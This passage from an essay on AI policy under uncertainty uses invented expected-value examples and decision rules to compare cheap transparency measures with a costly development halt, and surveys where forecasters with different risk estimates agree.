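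Developers might object that the paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if legislators pass stricter laws because of the information, democracy is working as it should.

### A cheap measure and a costly one

An invented example shows how far people who disagree about the risk can still agree on policy. In it, an existential catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value. Mandatory incident reports would use up 0.5 units and remove a tenth of the risk. A long halt to the most advanced AI training would use up 20 units and remove half of the risk. The benefit of each measure is the probability of catastrophe × the share of the risk removed × 1,000.

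| Estimate of the risk | Benefit of the cheap measure (cost 0.5) | Benefit of the costly measure (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 |

The 1% and 10% forecasters both support the cheap measure. They disagree about the costly one, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. Someone at 0.1% would reject both, unless incident reports had other benefits, such as fewer ordinary accidents.

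Whether the costly measure is justified also depends on how bad extinction would be. If the 1% forecaster counts future generations and puts the loss at 10,000 units, the measure is worth 50 units and they should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost.

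Another reader of their essay noticed that p(doom) doesn't reveal how much a policy would change the risk. Suppose the halt has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by half and a 40% chance of raising it by half, perhaps because less careful developers take the lead. On average it then removes only a tenth of the risk:

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Even by the 10% forecaster's estimate, a halt would now lose 20 units to gain 10. Two people who agree completely about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt if they differ on how much it would lose.

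### The value of waiting

These calculations follow standard expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and takes no account of confidence in that probability. A well-founded 5% and a hunch of 5% count the same, as they would in a single bet on the coin or the mayor's election. Confidence matters only if the person can learn something before deciding.

The expert in the previous section put the risk at 5%, and expected a year's research to move the figure to 15% (with a 23% chance) or 2% (with a 77% chance). If the government acts on this estimate and adopts the costly measure now, it gains 25 − 20 = 5 units on average. If it waits and the estimate rises to 15%, the measure will be worth 75 − 20 = 55 units. If the estimate falls to 2%, the government will drop the idea and lose nothing. The average gain from waiting is

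0.23 × 55 = 12.7 units.

So it is better to wait, provided the delay does no harm. If the expert's 5% were never going to change, waiting would gain nothing.

But delay may well do harm. If companies spend the year building dangerous systems, the measure might remove only a quarter of the risk by the time the government adopts it. Waiting would then be worth 0.23 × 17.5 = 4.0 units, and acting at once would be slightly better.

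The government could also adopt the measure now and repeal it if the estimate falls. If an unnecessary year of the measure means a loss of 2 units, the average gain is 0.23 × 55 − 0.77 × 2 = 11.1 units, nearly as much as from waiting, and people have some protection in the meantime. Acting early also has the advantage that a law can be reversed, unlike an extinction. The argument is weaker if laws are hard to repeal in practice, the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

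Waiting also helps only if somebody does the research. If that research depended on a law requiring companies to report what they know, the law would be worth up to 7.7 units in this example (12.7 − 5), even if it never prevented an accident. This is probably the best argument for process rules, and it applies to both sceptics and worried forecasters who think the evidence could change their minds.

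### Worst cases and precaution

Ellsberg's urn problem revealed that people dislike unknown odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Friedman and Zeckhauser say most decision theorists consider it misguided, but others have built it into formal rules. The economist Manski argues that policy analysts should report ranges instead of pretending to be certain, and that decision theory still allows reasonable choices based on those ranges.

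The choice a low-confidence forecast leads to depends on the decision rule. Suppose a government can say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, and is considering a costly measure that would certainly halve it.

| Rule | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average, with each order of magnitude equally credible (3.8%) | Benefit of 19, cost of 20 | Reject |
| Use the midpoint (about 10%) | Benefit of 50, cost of 20 | Adopt |
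| Prepare for the worst case (20%) | Expected loss of 120 with the measure, 200 without | Adopt |
| Minimise the greatest possible regret | Regret of up to 19.5 if adopted, up to 80 if not | Adopt |

(Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for a given level of risk.)

Preparing for the worst has the odd consequence that the case for drastic action gets stronger as people know less. Lohn observes that great ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". One of Lohn's triplets made catastrophe 99.7% plausible on almost no evidence. A government that treated this as the worst-case probability would pay almost 500 units, nearly half of everything at stake, to halve the risk.

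The rule doesn't always favour regulation either. If the costly measure might raise the risk by half, the worst-case expected loss is 320 units with the measure and 200 without it, so the government should reject it. Caution about AI and caution about government power can lead to opposite policies under the same rule.

The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is less exact. In Druzin and colleagues' version, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay might have irreversible consequences. They argue that the principle applies to AI because experts generally agree that the risk is above zero. That threshold is too low, because the risk of an alien invasion is also above zero. The principle is a good answer to someone who demands proof before doing anything, but governments can't use it to decide whether to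 require incident reports or halt development.

### Which kind of confidence a decision needs

Friedman and Zeckhauser connect each of their attributes to a different aspect of a decision. Evidence matters for ethics, because jurors shouldn't convict a defendant on a stereotype, however sure they feel. Agreement matters for legitimacy. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US State Department disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and many observers think the government should not have acted without conclusively answering that dissent. Responsiveness matters for timing, as it did for Obama and Bush.

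Thin evidence and wide disagreement among experts make it harder for a government to justify a policy in public, especially a harsh one. A criminal trial needs strong evidence and usually a unanimous jury because the court may send someone to prison. These weaknesses are therefore serious obstacles to a worldwide halt. They hardly matter for a rule requiring incident reports, because a company that has to file a safety report loses much less.

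Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration expected few of the questions due to be resolved by 2030 to narrow their disagreement about AI risk, so it makes little sense to wait for agreement. But some findings, such as an agreed way to control advanced AI, could change individual estimates a lot. That makes research valuable, but it isn't necessarily a reason to delay other action, because AI may become much more capable in the meantime.

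### What each side accepts

People with very different forecasts agree on several policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to automate its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. They all want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. They also agree that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

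*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends transparency rules and incident reports while noting that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for developers to report more. The California report counts modelling and historical comparison as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and others for setting a high standard of evidence, but that article applied the standard only to "highly committal policy". The two sides disagreed less about gathering evidence than the dispute suggested.

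Experts disagree, however, about restricting who can build or use powerful AI. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has proposed a deal between the United States and China that would put new AI chips under joint control and locate all existing ones (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*). Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits can last, because AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium, and they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through better defences for hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

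Most of these defences would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want to promote open models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control, so resilience doesn't avoid the disagreement entirely.

The shared policies also would not satisfy someone who is very worried. In the invented example, the cheap measure lowers a 10% risk only to 9%. The reader who asked whether uncertainty cuts both ways made the related point that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high.

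A compromise might be to agree now on what would trigger a halt. Some companies have already made "if-then" commitments, promises to add safeguards if their models reach a certain level of capability. A government could make a similar commitment to a halt, and the forecaster who puts the risk at 1% could accept it without accepting a halt today. But the trigger would have to mean the same thing to both sides. Explosive economic growth would not qualify, because the collaboration's participants disagreed about what it would mean.
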